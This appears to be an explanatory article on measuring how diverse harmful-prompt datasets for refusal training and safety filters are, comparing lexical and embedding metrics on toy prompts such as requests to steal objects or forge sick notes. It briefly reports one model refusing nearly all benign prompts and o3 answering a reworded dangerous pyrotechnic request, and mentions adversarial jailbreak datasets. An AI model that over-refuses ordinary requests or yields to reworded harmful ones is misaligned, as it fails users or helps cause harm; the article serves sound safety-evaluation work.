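# Measuring the diversity and coverage of harmful-prompt datasets

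## Harmful-prompt datasets and what "diverse" can mean

A harmful-prompt dataset is a collection of requests that a chatbot should refuse or treat with care, because answering them could cause harm. AI companies and academic groups build these datasets to train chatbots to decline dangerous requests, train separate filters that screen what users type, and test whether the training worked. The builders often describe their datasets as diverse, which can mean that a dataset covers many kinds of harm, phrases requests for one kind of harm in many ways, or resembles what people really type into chatbots. A dataset can have any one of these qualities without the others.

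### What counts as a harmful prompt

Researchers have no agreed definition of a harmful prompt. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of safety filters from Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers prompts that raise a potentially harmful topic or are meant to draw an unsafe answer out of a model. It sorts them into nine categories, including violence, non-violent crime, self-harm, personal information and copyright, and uses a middle label, "controversial", for prompts whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the people they had recruited decide what it meant.

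These choices change the labels. The largest Qwen filter has a strict mode, which treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. On Aegis, an existing set of labelled prompts, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0 on F1, a score out of 100 that drops with both misses and false alarms. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, loose mode did better, scoring 82.8 to strict mode's 68.9. The people who labelled the two sets probably used different thresholds for what counts as harmful, so a count of "harmful prompts" in one set doesn't measure quite the same thing as a count in the other.

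### What developers do with the prompts

In refusal training, a developer trains a chatbot on harmful prompts until it learns to decline them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models to learn a boundary between prompts to answer fully and prompts to refuse outright. The paper tests o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. o3 fully answered the prompt worded like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter. A dataset with only one wording per harm would have missed this difference.

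For GPT-5, OpenAI switched from classifying the request to scoring the answer. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative gets more than one that doesn't. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work in this direction. The shift changes what a good dataset has to contain, because much of the difficulty now comes from dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and dangerous applications.

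A guard model is a separate classifier that takes a prompt, and often the chatbot's reply as well, and outputs a label such as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team trained the main version of its guard model on more than 1.19 million labelled samples. Some were harmless look-alikes, such as a request for a cake recipe worded just like a request for bomb-making instructions, so that the filter would not learn to flag a prompt because of its verb. Tests of refusal need look-alikes too, because a model that refuses nearly everything would otherwise score well. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares the open model of that name with several others, one of which refused 99.6% of a test set's harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the benign ones.

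Harmful prompts also differ in how directly they state the request. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) separates "vanilla" prompts, which state it plainly, from "adversarial" prompts, which present it using one or more tactics that make a model more likely to answer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that 400 direct prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, average about 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), while 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the WildTeaming project's dataset, average about 142. Most of the text in a typical adversarial prompt probably comes from the tactics. The tactics in a prompt can vary independently of the harm it requests.

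### Where the prompts come from

Log-derived sets consist of prompts that researchers select from records of real conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where anyone could chat with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors from about 210,000 IP addresses agreed to the release through the site's terms of use. *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is based on a random sample of opening messages sent to the demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the sample with some help from automatic filters. The resulting dataset has 10,166 prompts, most of them harmless.

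A dataset built by running an automatic filter over a chat log can miss most of the harmful prompts in it. Zheng and colleagues tagged their conversations with OpenAI's moderation filter and warned that it probably missed many harmful ones. Lin and colleagues found that the OpenAI filter of the time caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts in their human-labelled test set. A log also may not reflect ordinary use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that the LMSYS conversations are evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical prompts built on one template, which someone may have submitted by script.

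Researchers build crowd-written sets by recruiting people to write harmful requests or provoke bad answers. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, gave them a short list of example topics, and asked them to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. They told the workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per attempt. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, but roughly 50 people wrote about 80% of them, so the set reflects far fewer writing styles than the number of contributors suggests.

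In generated sets, a language model writes the prompts from a list of topics, a template or some examples. WildJailbreak contains 262,000 prompts with responses, in direct and wrapped forms and with benign look-alikes of each. Its prompts are synthetic, but their tactics came from chat logs. The Qwen Team broke its safety policy into a fine-grained taxonomy (a fixed list of harm categories), collected a few seed prompts for each category, and had models write more, giving them one keyword at a time to vary the vocabulary. Models also wrote every prompt in DiagSafe, the test set that *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) introduces, using a constructed taxonomy and no real user queries. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which presents another synthetic set, notes as a limitation that its prompts may not fully reflect what users would ask on their own.

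Researchers also often write prompts themselves. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, systematically reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, including tests of social bias and moral values as well as harmful requests. Of these, 70 were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them, and another 26 expanded human-written templates. Language models generated 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023 entirely. Very few datasets contained natural conversations between users and chatbots. Röttger and colleagues doubt that templates or models can imitate the "messiness" of real use, though a review of this kind cannot settle the question.

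Two of their findings suggest that a large dataset is not necessarily a varied one. HolisticBias, a test of social bias, contains about 460,000 test cases built from 26 sentence templates and around 600 descriptive terms. And of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, so combining several datasets may introduce duplicates. The clearest gap is in language, since 113 of the 144 datasets are in English only. A newer catalogue, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), reports that English-only tests still dominate and that the best-known benchmarks concentrate on familiar risks.

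### Variety, balance and disparity

The most useful vocabulary for describing diversity comes from outside computing. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) compared how ecologists, economists, energy planners and others used the word and found the same three properties in their usage. *Variety* is the number of kinds, *balance* is how evenly the items are spread across those kinds, and *disparity* is how different the kinds are from one another. Increasing any one while the others stay fixed increases diversity, but none is sufficient alone.

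Stirling's examples show why. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, although the beetle community has greater variety. An energy system that gets 90% of its supply from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources, although the first system has greater disparity.

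Counting kinds of harm requires deciding where one kind stops and the next begins, which is already a judgement about disparity. The Qwen taxonomy puts hacking, illicit drug production and stealing in a single category. If each had its own category, the same prompts would count as three kinds of harm. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* notes that variety can never exceed the number of types in the classification, so a short list of harms limits the variety a dataset can show, whatever prompts it contains.

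One also has to say what is varying. In a harmful-prompt set there are two candidates, the harm that the user asks for and the phrasing of the request, and each has its own variety, balance and disparity:

| | Harm asked for | Phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | How many kinds of harm appear? | How many ways of asking appear? |
| Balance | Does one harm account for most of the prompts? | Does one template, tactic or writer account for most of them? |
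| Disparity | Are the harms close relatives or far apart? | Do the wordings differ by a word, or in structure, length and tone? |

Published claims of diversity refer to different cells of this table, and papers often don't specify which. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports more diverse attacks than earlier methods found, but this mostly concerns phrasing, since it counts distinct tactics and distinct rewordings of a given request. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that their attacks looked more diverse than those in an earlier crowd-written set, but that they had not quantified this. Their data is concentrated among 50 prolific writers, which is relevant to the balance of phrasing but doesn't establish the range of harms covered.

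Many of the tools for measuring these things rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The model that produces an embedding is called an encoder, and one small, popular encoder gives every sentence 384 numbers. Designers train encoders to give similar texts similar lists, so a tool can treat each prompt as a point in space and measure how widely the points scatter. What counts as similar depends on the encoder. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 21 such measures and reports that they could not detect differences in topic when used with an encoder built to register writing style. The distinction between meaning and style also does not exactly match the distinction between harm and phrasing. The text wrapped around a request has its own meaning, so an encoder trained on meaning will register that text along with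 the harm.

### Two toy sets

Two invented sets, each with eight mild prompts, illustrate the difference. Set A uses one sentence template with eight different objects. Set B covers four topics, with two differently worded prompts for each.

| | Set A | Set B | Topic in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I steal a bicycle? | Help me cheat in tomorrow's exam. | exam cheating |
| 2 | How do I steal a book? | Ways to copy answers during tests? | exam cheating |
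| 3 | How do I steal a lamp? | Write a fake doctor's sick note. | forged note |
| 4 | How do I steal a kettle? | Forge medical proof I was ill. | forged note |
| 5 | How do I steal a jacket? | How can I read her diary? | snooping |
| 6 | How do I steal a guitar? | Get into my sister's private journal. | snooping |
| 7 | How do I steal a phone? | Invent a nasty rumour about Sam. | rumours |
| 8 | How do I steal a sandwich? | Which lies would embarrass a classmate? | rumours |

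Sets A and B each have eight distinct prompts of six words, so they can't be distinguished by number of prompts or word count. The prompts in set A all start with the same five words, so they share one phrasing, whereas set B has eight phrasings because no two of its prompts share a pair of adjacent words.

The number of harms in set A depends on how they are classified. Most taxonomies would file all of its prompts under theft, which gives a variety of one. Someone who considered stealing a phone and stealing a sandwich different offences could argue for more, and counting by object gives eight. Set B has four topics with two prompts each, which is a perfectly even balance, and the topics are further apart than bicycles and kettles. But it contains only four distinct requests, because the two prompts in each pair mean the same thing. A measure that looks only at wording will miss this duplication,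 since the paired prompts share almost no words.

### Diversity, coverage and representativeness

Everything so far describes a dataset by itself, but people who call a dataset diverse are often comparing it with something else. They may mean *coverage*, which is whether it includes all the harms on some list. Or they may mean *representativeness*, which is whether its proportions match those of some population, such as the prompts a chatbot receives in a typical week. Both require a target, which can be a taxonomy or a *reference set*, a collection of prompts that stands for what the dataset should cover or resemble. The Qwen Team aimed for coverage by generating prompts for every category in its own policy, while Lin and colleagues aimed for representativeness by trying to match the true distribution of toxicity in conversations with chatbots.

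Suppose a school runs a homework chatbot, and that 90% of the dubious requests it receives ask for an essay to hand in as the pupil's own work. The other 10% divide equally among exam cheating, forged notes, snooping, rumours and theft, at 2% each. With those six kinds as the target, each of the following sets does well on one question and badly on the other two:

| Set | Diversity | Coverage | Representativeness |
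|---|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts on ten unrelated matters outside school: dodging a train fare, spray-painting a wall, faking a product review and so on | High: ten kinds, evenly spread | None of the six kinds | None: no kind in common |
| 100 prompts: 95 asking for rumours, one for each of the other five kinds | Low: nearly all one kind | All six kinds | Poor: rumours are 95% of the set and 2% of the target |
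| Ten prompts: nine asking for an essay, one for a forged note | Low: nearly all one kind | Two of the six kinds | About as good as ten prompts allow |

Toy set B covers four of the six kinds, or 67%, but those four kinds make up only 8% of the school chatbot's traffic. Set B contains no essay requests. Set A covers one kind, theft, which makes up 2% of the traffic.

Coverage and representativeness conflict when some harms are much more common than others in the target distribution. Random sampling is the standard way to get representative proportions, but a small random sample often misses rare harms. If a harm makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample of 100 prompts has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of containing no example of it, and a sample of ten has about an 82% chance. These omissions matter because there is no reason to expect rare harms to be minor.

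The natural remedy is to take equal numbers from each category, but the sample then no longer reflects how common each category is. To train a moderation model on their logs, Zheng and colleagues took the top 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories, even though about 34,000 of the flagged conversations involved sexual content and fewer than 900 involved self-harm. That seems right for training a filter, which has to recognise self-harm even if it is rare. But the same balanced set would give a poor estimate of how often the filter makes mistakes in use, because it would give errors on sexual content the same weight as errors on self-harm. A sample like ToxicChat's is better for that purpose, though it would contain few examples of anything rare.

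## Variety of wording: n-gram overlap and compression

Variety of phrasing is the easiest kind of diversity to measure, because a program can count repeated words without information about their meaning. The usual scores are based on n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent words (a run of two is a bigram), or on how much a file compressor can shrink the text. These scores separate the two toy sets, but set B's are nearly perfect even though half of its prompts repeat the request made in the previous prompt.

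### Distinct-n and n-gram entropy

Distinct-n is the share of a set's n-grams that differ from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

Each six-word toy prompt contains five bigrams, so each set has 40. In set A, "how do", "do I", "I steal" and "steal a" appear in every prompt and only the last bigram changes. Set A therefore has 4 + 8 = 12 different bigrams and a distinct-2 of 12/40, or 0.30. In set B no bigram occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 40/40, or 1.

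Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced the score in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* while trying to fix chatbots that answered almost everything with "I don't know". They divided by the number of words instead of the number of n-grams, which would give 0.25 for set A and 0.83 for set B. Both versions are in use, so a distinct-2 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is.

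Distinct-n takes no account of how evenly a set uses its n-grams. N-gram entropy does:

H = −Σ p(g) · log₂ p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of all n-grams that are the n-gram g, and the sum runs over every distinct n-gram. In set A, four bigrams each make up 8/40 of the total and eight each make up 1/40, which gives an entropy of 2.92 bits. Set B's 40 equally common bigrams give 5.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of bigrams, which is how many equally common bigrams would have the same entropy. Set A's effective number is about 7.6, well below its 12 distinct bigrams, because four of them make up 80% of the total.

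The number of different n-grams and the evenness of their use can change in opposite directions. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compares texts from a language model before and after nine generations of training on its own output. In one setting, distinct-2, distinct-3, a repetition score and Self-BLEU (defined below) all changed by 0.024 or less, with no consistent direction across five runs. On the same texts, an entropy that depends only on the number of different items fell by 0.81 bits, a drop of roughly 40% in that number. Another entropy, which gives more weight to common items, rose by 0.94 bits. The model was using fewer different items more evenly, a change that was barely visible in the standard scores.

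### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a score for machine translation that measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in human reference translations. The four-word version, BLEU-4, works out what share of the text's single words, bigrams, three-word runs and four-word runs occur in the references, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also penalises texts that are shorter than the references. Self-BLEU applies this within a single set V, using each text in turn as the translation and the others as references:

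Self-BLEU(V) = average, over every text t in V, of BLEU(t, all the other texts in V)

Lower values mean more varied wording. All the prompts in set A start with the same five words, so the four shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, and the fourth root of that is 0.76. Set B scores 0 because its prompts have no bigrams in common. Some versions of BLEU replace zeros with small numbers, which would give a slightly higher score.

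Papers use the name "Self-BLEU" for several different calculations. These can differ in the longest n-gram they count. *Texygen* (2018), which introduced the score, gives one model 0.916 when counting up to bigrams and 0.408 when counting up to five-word runs. They can also differ in whether they compare each text with all the others together or with one at a time, averaging over every possible pair. Suppose a set has 100 six-word prompts in 50 pairs, where the prompts in a pair differ only in the last word and different pairs have no words in common. Self-BLEU is 0.76 if all the other texts serve as references together, because the references for each prompt include its near-duplicate. It is 0.008 if the score is averaged over every possible pair, because each prompt resembles only one of the other 99.

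This affects how much a low score can prove. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which presents a synthetic test set for AI agents that act on someone's behalf, reports Self-BLEU-4 values of 0.011 and 0.020 for its two groups of user requests and distinct-2 above 0.22. It cites these values as confirmation that template-level repetition is effectively gone. But it describes its Self-BLEU as a measure of pairwise similarity, which suggests averaging over pairs. If so, a set built from 50 templates as rigid as set A's, each filled with 40 different objects, would score about 0.015, with a distinct-2 of 0.22. The requests in *Loyal Agents* may well be varied, but these scores can't rule out a set made entirely from templates.

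Set size also affects the version that uses all the other texts together, since a larger set offers more places to find a match. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, needed to compare collections of test prompts that differed in size. They averaged Self-BLEU over subsets of equal size k:

Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(V) = average of Self-BLEU(W) over all subsets W of V that contain k texts

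There are too many subsets to score them all, so they sampled 100. Earlier work had often used a single random subset, which gives a noisier estimate. The score also depends on the subset size k. In the set of 50 pairs, a prompt in a random subset of ten has its twin there only 9 times in 99, so Self-BLEU⁽¹⁰⁾ is about 0.07, compared with 0.76 for the full set. Small subsets allow a fair comparison between two datasets but hide thinly spread repetition.

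Subsets also save time, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. A dataset of 50,000 prompts has about 1.25 billion pairs. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) estimated that computing the pairwise scores for datasets of about that size would take between 48 and 800 hours, and left the scores out.

### Compression ratios

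A file compressor such as gzip shrinks text by replacing repeated strings with short pointers to an earlier copy. The more a set repeats itself, the smaller the compressed file. Shaib and colleagues join all the texts together and compute:

compression ratio = size of the original text ÷ size of the compressed text

With set A, the compressor stores "How do I steal a" once, then adds little more than a pointer and a new noun for each prompt. Set B barely shrinks because it has almost no repeated text. Eight prompts are too few for a reliable ratio, however, because the compressed file also includes some fixed overhead. In large sets, the order of the prompts affects the ratio, because gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly a thousand prompts as short as these. Shuffling a set sorted by template could therefore make it look more diverse.

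A high ratio under this formula means low diversity. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses the inverse ratio, so low values mean low diversity. Shaib and colleagues describe the ratio in words as compressed size over original size, but the values they report are all above 2 and follow the formula given here.

The part-of-speech version replaces every word with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb, and compresses the sequence of categories. It detects repeated sentence structure even when all the words change. Set A becomes the same six categories repeated eight times. Set B appears less varied on this measure than on the others because "Write a fake doctor's sick note" and "Invent a nasty rumour about Sam" both open with a verb, an article, an adjective and a noun.

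| Score | Set A | Set B | More varied wording gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.30 | 1.00 | a higher score |
| Bigram entropy | 2.92 bits | 5.32 bits | a higher score |
| Self-BLEU-4 | 0.76 | 0 | a lower score |
| Compression ratio | high | low | a lower score |
| Part-of-speech compression ratio | very high | moderate | a lower score |

### Length, set size and gibberish

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer or sets get larger, because every added word increases the total number of n-grams but only new words or combinations increase the number of distinct ones. Extending set A from eight objects to eighty would add 72 new nouns but lower distinct-2 from 0.30 to 0.21.

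Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, demonstrated the effect of length by scoring sets of 2,000 sentences, with a different sentence length for each set. Some sentences came from film subtitles and others from an artificial source whose word probabilities never changed. Distinct-n dropped sharply with length in both cases. Their remedy is to divide the number of different words by the number one would expect from random draws:

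expectation-adjusted distinct = N ÷ (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different words in the set, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different words after C draws from a vocabulary in which every word is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 30,522 and a set of 100,000 words, the expected number is about 29,400. If the set contains 10,000 different words, the plain score is 0.10 and the adjusted score is 0.34. The adjustment barely changes the toy sets' scores, because 48 draws from such a large vocabulary would rarely repeat a word.

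Liu and colleagues compared ten dialogue systems and measured each score's rank correlation with human judgements of diversity. The correlation was 0.62 for the adjusted score and 0.42 for the plain score on one dataset, and 0.65 and 0.62 on another. The gain is modest and the sample of systems is small. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the adjusted score length-independent, but Liu and colleagues found that it still fell with length on Twitter data, and advised checking it on one's own data before using it.

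A cruder remedy is to cut all texts to the same length. *SPA* (2026), which compares methods of rewriting articles into training data, discards texts under 100 words and truncates the rest to 100. This would work badly for harmful prompts. Direct requests like HarmBench's average only about 18 tokens, so a 100-word minimum would discard nearly all of them. Cutting everything to 18 tokens instead would leave only the opening of each adversarial prompt, which may not include the request. It seems better to score direct and adversarial prompts separately and report their average lengths.

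Ignoring length can change which dataset appears more diverse. Shaib and colleagues compared five collections of instructions used to train chatbots. Dolly had the best (lowest) compression ratio at 2.58, followed by Super-NaturalInstructions at 2.68 and Open Assistant at 2.89. When they controlled for length, the order of these three reversed, with Open Assistant at 2.37, Super-NaturalInstructions at 2.46 and Dolly at 2.83.

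Meaningless text can score as diverse, and adjusting for length doesn't fix this. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* that a model producing random words would get a perfect Self-BLEU score. Random words also have high distinct-n and entropy, and they compress poorly. In a harmful-prompt set, typing errors, pasted code and failed generations would improve the scores in the same way. A quality filter therefore has to come before any diversity measurement, and it should check that each prompt is readable and still asks for something harmful.

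### Which scores agree

Shaib and colleagues tested whether these scores measure the same thing, using six language models' summaries of 500 articles from each of two news datasets. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with the other n-gram scores but only weakly with Self-BLEU. Scores related to distinct-n all correlated strongly with text length, while Self-BLEU did not. The researchers recommend reporting the two compression ratios, Self-BLEU and self-repetition, which is based on how many other texts reuse each four-word run in a text. They also recommend always reporting average length with the scores.

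Self-BLEU may be less independent of length than it appears. On one of the two news datasets, seven of the nine text sources scored 0.003 or less, and scores that vary so little can't correlate strongly with length. The other two, the models Mistral and StableBeluga, scored 0.036 and 0.047. Both scores fell to 0 after Shaib and colleagues truncated the summaries, possibly because the repeated phrases came near the end.

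The compression ratios were more informative. On the other news dataset, summaries by the model FlanT5 and by journalists both averaged 21 words, so length can't explain differences in their scores. FlanT5 had a compression ratio of 2.67 against the journalists' 2.28, and a part-of-speech ratio of 6.22 against 5.41. Their Self-BLEU scores were 0.001 and 0. For harmful prompts, which often come from templates, the part-of-speech ratio looks like the most useful of these scores. This is an extrapolation, because the study covered English news summaries and did not collect human judgements of diversity.

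### Many fillings for few templates

Varied wording does not guarantee varied requests, and the difference is easiest to see in a dataset built openly from templates. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) set out to create harmful prompts in languages that safety datasets neglect. They had a language model replace the words that made each English prompt harmful with labelled slots, translate the template, and write two paraphrases of it. The model then filled each template up to five times, and a second model checked that the results were harmful and coherent. One part of the dataset starts from 200 HarmBench requests and covers 60 languages, with three templates per request in each language.

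Neuwinger and colleagues checked whether the generator kept repeating the same few fillings. The 311,986 slot fills in the harmful prompts contained 219,225 distinct entities, a ratio of 0.70. Some of these were grammatical variants of the same word, but cutting every word to its first five letters only lowered the ratio to 0.65. The effective number of entities was 171,186, so the total did not come from a few very common entities and many rare ones.

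This shows that the generator did not get stuck, which is what Neuwinger and colleagues set out to check, but not that the dataset contains anything close to 219,225 kinds of request. The count treats an entity as new in each language, so one famous software exploit that appears in all 60 languages counts 60 times. All the fillings also go into templates made from the same 200 requests. Neuwinger and colleagues say that the scale comes from varying each starting prompt, and list the fixed templates as a limitation.

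The result would also differ if they had scored whole prompts. If an 18-word template has a one-word slot in the middle and five different words fill it, the ratio of distinct fillings is 5/5. But each prompt has 17 bigrams, 15 of which never change, so distinct-2 for the five prompts is (15 + 10)/85, or 0.29. Anyone reporting a diversity figure for a templated dataset needs to specify whether it describes the fillings or the prompts.

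The same study clearly illustrates the set-size problem. For one type of slot, the generator had to choose from a fixed pool of local people, groups and events. In the HarmBench part of the dataset, 13,138 fills of this slot contained 1,996 distinct entities, a ratio of 0.15. A larger part used slightly more distinct entities, 2,317, but had 122,027 fills, so its ratio was about eight times lower, at 0.02.

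### When words vary more than meaning

Wording can also vary without templates while the content stays narrow. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 language models and scored each model's texts in three ways. Token diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU, averaged over versions of Self-BLEU that count runs of up to three, four and five words. Sentence diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between each text's embedding and those of its 16 nearest neighbours. Topic diversity is the share of topics, out of all those found by a clustering program, that appear in the model's texts.

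Nine of the models went through the full set of 57 harm subcategories. Three of them show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model | Token diversity | Sentence diversity | Topics reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.490 | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.764 | 0.504 | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.797 | 0.390 | 39.8% |

GPT-5.4-Nano ranked second of the nine models on token diversity but second from last on the other two measures. By Self-BLEU alone, it would look more varied than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which covered far more topics. Across models, the three scores were positively correlated (0.47 to 0.51), so variety of wording gives some information about variety of content. However, Ma and colleagues measured what models wrote when they misbehaved, not the prompts in a safety dataset, and the correlations might differ for short requests. In 2015, Li and colleagues also found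 that a technique they tried increased variety of wording but not of meaning, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

### What a good lexical score establishes

A bad score is stronger evidence than a good one. If a set of readable prompts has low distinct-2, high Self-BLEU and a high compression ratio compared with another set of similar size and length, its prompts share a lot of wording, and someone should check for templates or duplicates. Good scores make widespread copying unlikely, as long as the version of Self-BLEU used can detect it. They are weak evidence of variety in tone or formality, which researchers can measure with encoders trained on writing style, and no evidence of how many harms the set covers. A hundred carefully reworded requests for the same forged sick note could score as well as a hundred requests for different things.

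A dataset can also improve as its wording becomes less varied. Harmless look-alikes are deliberately written to resemble harmful prompts, so adding them lowers the lexical diversity of the whole dataset but makes it better for training a filter to tell the two apart. The harmful prompts should therefore have their own score. Otherwise, a developer trying to raise the overall score may remove the look-alikes.

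## Variety of meaning: diversity scores computed on embeddings

Scores that count shared words can't distinguish a new request from an old one reworded. Embeddings should help, because an encoder trained on meaning ought to place "Write a fake doctor's sick note" close to "Forge medical proof I was ill", although the two have no words in common. Most embedding-based scores use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is larger. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity.

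A diversity score reduces the n(n − 1)/2 pairwise distances between n prompts to one number. Su and colleagues found 21 ways in the literature to score a set of embeddings. The table below applies seven of them to idealised versions of the two toy sets. In the idealised set A, any two prompts have a similarity of 0.8, since they are all about how to steal something. In the idealised set B, the two prompts on each topic have a similarity of 1, and prompts on different topics have a similarity of 0. Real encoders would give less tidy values.

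| Score | Set A | Set B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.20 | 0.86 | B |
| Chamfer distance | 0.20 | 0 | A |
| Minimum-spanning-tree length | 1.4 | 3.0 | B |
| Cluster inertia, one cluster | 1.4 | 6.0 | B |
| Cluster inertia, four clusters | 0.8 | 0 | A |
| Log-determinant | −9.4 | −52.5 | A |
| Graph entropy | 15.6 | 14.3 | A |
| Vendi Score | 2.24 | 4.00 | B |

Three scores favour set B, three favour set A, and cluster inertia can favour either. Set A contains eight versions of one harm, with no exact repeats, while set B contains four unrelated harms, each included twice. Set B seems better for most uses of a harmful-prompt set, so the scores that favour set A need explanation.

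### Adding up distances

Mean pairwise distance is the commonest choice:

mean pairwise distance = sum of d(i, j) over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Here d(i, j) is the cosine distance between prompts i and j. Set B has 28 pairs, of which 24 are at distance 1 and 4 are at distance 0, so the mean distance is 24/28.

This score barely changes as topics are added beyond the first few. A large set divided evenly among m wholly dissimilar topics scores about 1 − 1/m, which is 0.90 for ten topics and 0.98 for fifty. Friedman and Dieng (2023) raised this objection in *The Vendi Score*, where they proposed their own measure. Because the score changes so little, single values are also hard to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.19 among prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, another common set of harmful requests. That is a mean distance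 of 0.81, about what five wholly dissimilar topics would produce.

Mean distance is also highest when items cluster at the extremes. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Putting four points on each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points over the square gives 0.71. A prompt set could likewise score well by repeating a few very different requests and leaving out everything in between.

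Chamfer distance uses only each prompt's nearest neighbour:

Chamfer distance = average, over every prompt i, of the smallest d(i, j)

The nearest-neighbour score exposes near-duplicates well, and set B scores 0 because every prompt has a twin. But it doesn't measure how far apart the topics are, and one outlier can raise it more than a lot of variety does. Mironov and Prokhorenkova point out that 16 points score higher with 15 in one corner and one elsewhere than with two at each of eight different locations. The same idea gives a measure of coverage if the neighbours come from a reference set.

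A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, and its total length is the score:

minimum-spanning-tree length = sum of d(i, j) over the n − 1 links in the tree

In set B, the links between twins have length 0 and joining the four topics takes three links of length 1, for a total of 3. In set A, seven links of 0.2 add up to 1.4. Duplicates therefore leave the score unchanged, which seems about right. The weakness is that the length grows as items that aren't duplicates are added. If set A had 17 items instead of eight, its tree would have length 3.2, more than set B's. The tree also leaves out most of the distances, so four points on a line at 0, 0, 1 and 1 have the same tree length as four points evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

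### Clusters, volumes and evenness

To compute cluster inertia, a standard clustering program called K-means first divides the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters:

cluster inertia = sum, over every prompt, of its squared distance from the centre of its cluster

The distances here are straight-line distances between embeddings scaled to length 1. With a single cluster, set B scores far higher than set A. With four clusters, each topic in set B gets its own cluster, and set B's score drops to 0. The number of clusters can therefore change which dataset appears more diverse, so anyone reporting the score has to state that number. K-means also starts from random positions, so two runs on the same prompts can give different results.

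The log-determinant measures the volume of the box that has the embeddings as its edges. Similar embeddings make a flatter box:

log-determinant = log det(K + εI)

K is the table of all pairwise similarities, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tiny number, 0.000001 in Su and colleagues' version. All logarithms in this section are natural. A duplicate flattens the box, so without ε the score would be minus infinity. Each of Set B's four duplicates contributes log(0.000001), or −13.8, which explains its very low score. Large sets have this problem even without duplicates, because embeddings of 384 numbers span at most 384 directions. For 10,000 prompts, at least 9,616 of the box's dimensions are flat, and ε alone determines their contribution.

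Graph entropy converts each prompt's distances to all the others into shares that add up to 1, and measures how even the shares are:

graph entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i, j) · log f(i, j), where f(i, j) = d(i, j) ÷ Σₖ d(i, k)

Each prompt in set A is equally far from the seven others and contributes log 7, the maximum for a set of eight. In set B, each prompt's twin has a share of zero and the other six prompts have equal shares, so each prompt contributes log 6. Using shares removes the scale of the distances, so set A would get the same maximum score even if every pair of its prompts had a similarity of 0.99 and they all meant practically the same thing.

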